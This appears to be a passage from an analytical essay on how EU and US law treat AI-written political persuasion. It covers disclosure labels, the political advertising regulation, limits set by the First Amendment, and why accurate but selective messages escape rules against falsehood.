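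A machine-readable mark would help platforms find AI-written text, but it does not warn readers, and rewording the text with another model can remove it. The duty to disclose AI-written text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. This large exemption is reasonable for newspapers, but the operators of a fake news site could also claim to have an editor. Even when a publisher complies, readers see the kind of label that made no detectable difference to persuasion in the experiments.

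The ban on manipulation covers only techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. It would almost certainly not cover a 50-word argument that a carbon tax is fair to children, even if a hidden sponsor had sent a different argument to everyone else.

Regulation 2024/900 comes closer to addressing tailored propaganda. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that when advertisers use personal data to decide who sees an advertisement, recipients must also be told the main criteria and logic behind the selection. For online political advertising, the regulation allows such targeting only with data that people have provided themselves and with their explicit consent. It bans profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions or religion.

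These limits protect privacy, but they may do little to reduce persuasion, since personal details added little to a message's effect in most experiments. A sponsor can also tailor messages without personal data by placing the national strength message on a conservative website and the fairness message on a liberal one. The regulation would still require a label and the sponsor's name if these messages were political advertisements. A covert operation that posts through fake accounts would ignore both requirements, so the authorities would have to find the operators before enforcing the rules.

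Naming the sponsor at least gives readers a clue to its purpose. In the chatbot experiment, disclosing purpose worked better than disclosing the use of AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the political advertising rules are a better model for persuasive chatbots than a label saying only that the content is AI-generated. A deployer could still misstate its purpose, so they argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

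### The position in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI-written political text. Gallegos and colleagues mention two 2023 bills that called for labels, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, but Congress passed neither. Wittenberg and colleagues note that California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires disclosures for AI-generated images, video and audio. It does not cover text, so it would not apply to any of the three carbon tax messages. Several other states have rules on deceptive AI images or recordings of candidates.

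Older election laws still apply when a model writes the text. Federal rules require many paid political advertisements to name who paid for them, and they forbid foreign nationals to spend money on American elections. Because these rules cover money and sponsors, enforcing them doesn't require deciding which arguments are acceptable. They are hard to enforce against an anonymous account run from abroad.

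The First Amendment also limits what American lawmakers can do, because it protects most political speech from government restriction, including much that is misleading. Courts would very likely strike down a law against one-sided arguments for a carbon tax.

### Why a true but selective message escapes

Rules against false claims don't cover a message built from accurate but selective figures. A court could not point to an untrue sentence in it, even if it gave readers a lopsided picture of the carbon tax.

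A rule requiring balance would be hard to apply because every short message leaves something out. If supporters of the tax had to mention petrol prices, opponents would presumably have to mention floods, and both might have to mention the rebate to households, the effect on jobs and what other countries are doing. Somebody would have to decide which omissions matter, and a government with that power could use it against its critics.

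Rules also can't easily single out framing done by a language model. A sentence affects a reader the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, and many writers now use a model for part of their work. Enforcing such a rule would require detecting AI-written text, which nobody can do reliably when the text is short.

Restricting lawful persuasion would also block many useful messages. A charity with two employees can use a model to explain its case to people who don't share its values, which it could not otherwise afford. Conversations with AI have made people warmer towards transgender people, raised money for Save the Children and corrected mistaken beliefs about economics. People who disagree with one of these causes may call its messages propaganda, but a rule strict enough to stop those messages would also stop their own. It would restrict honest groups but not covert operators, who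 would keep using downloaded models.

Disclosure does damage too, though less. In the chatbot experiment, people who saw the instructions thought worse of the campaign, even though it had only argued for a policy with facts and evidence while hiding its aim. A health ministry that openly used a chatbot to promote vaccination might meet the same suspicion.

Rules against concealment avoid most of these problems. A ban on fake accounts and hidden sponsors does not require anyone to judge whether an argument is fair, and it covers true messages as well as false ones. A charity could still frame its case as it likes under its own name, but a rich sponsor could also send every group a different true message, as long as it put its name on each one.
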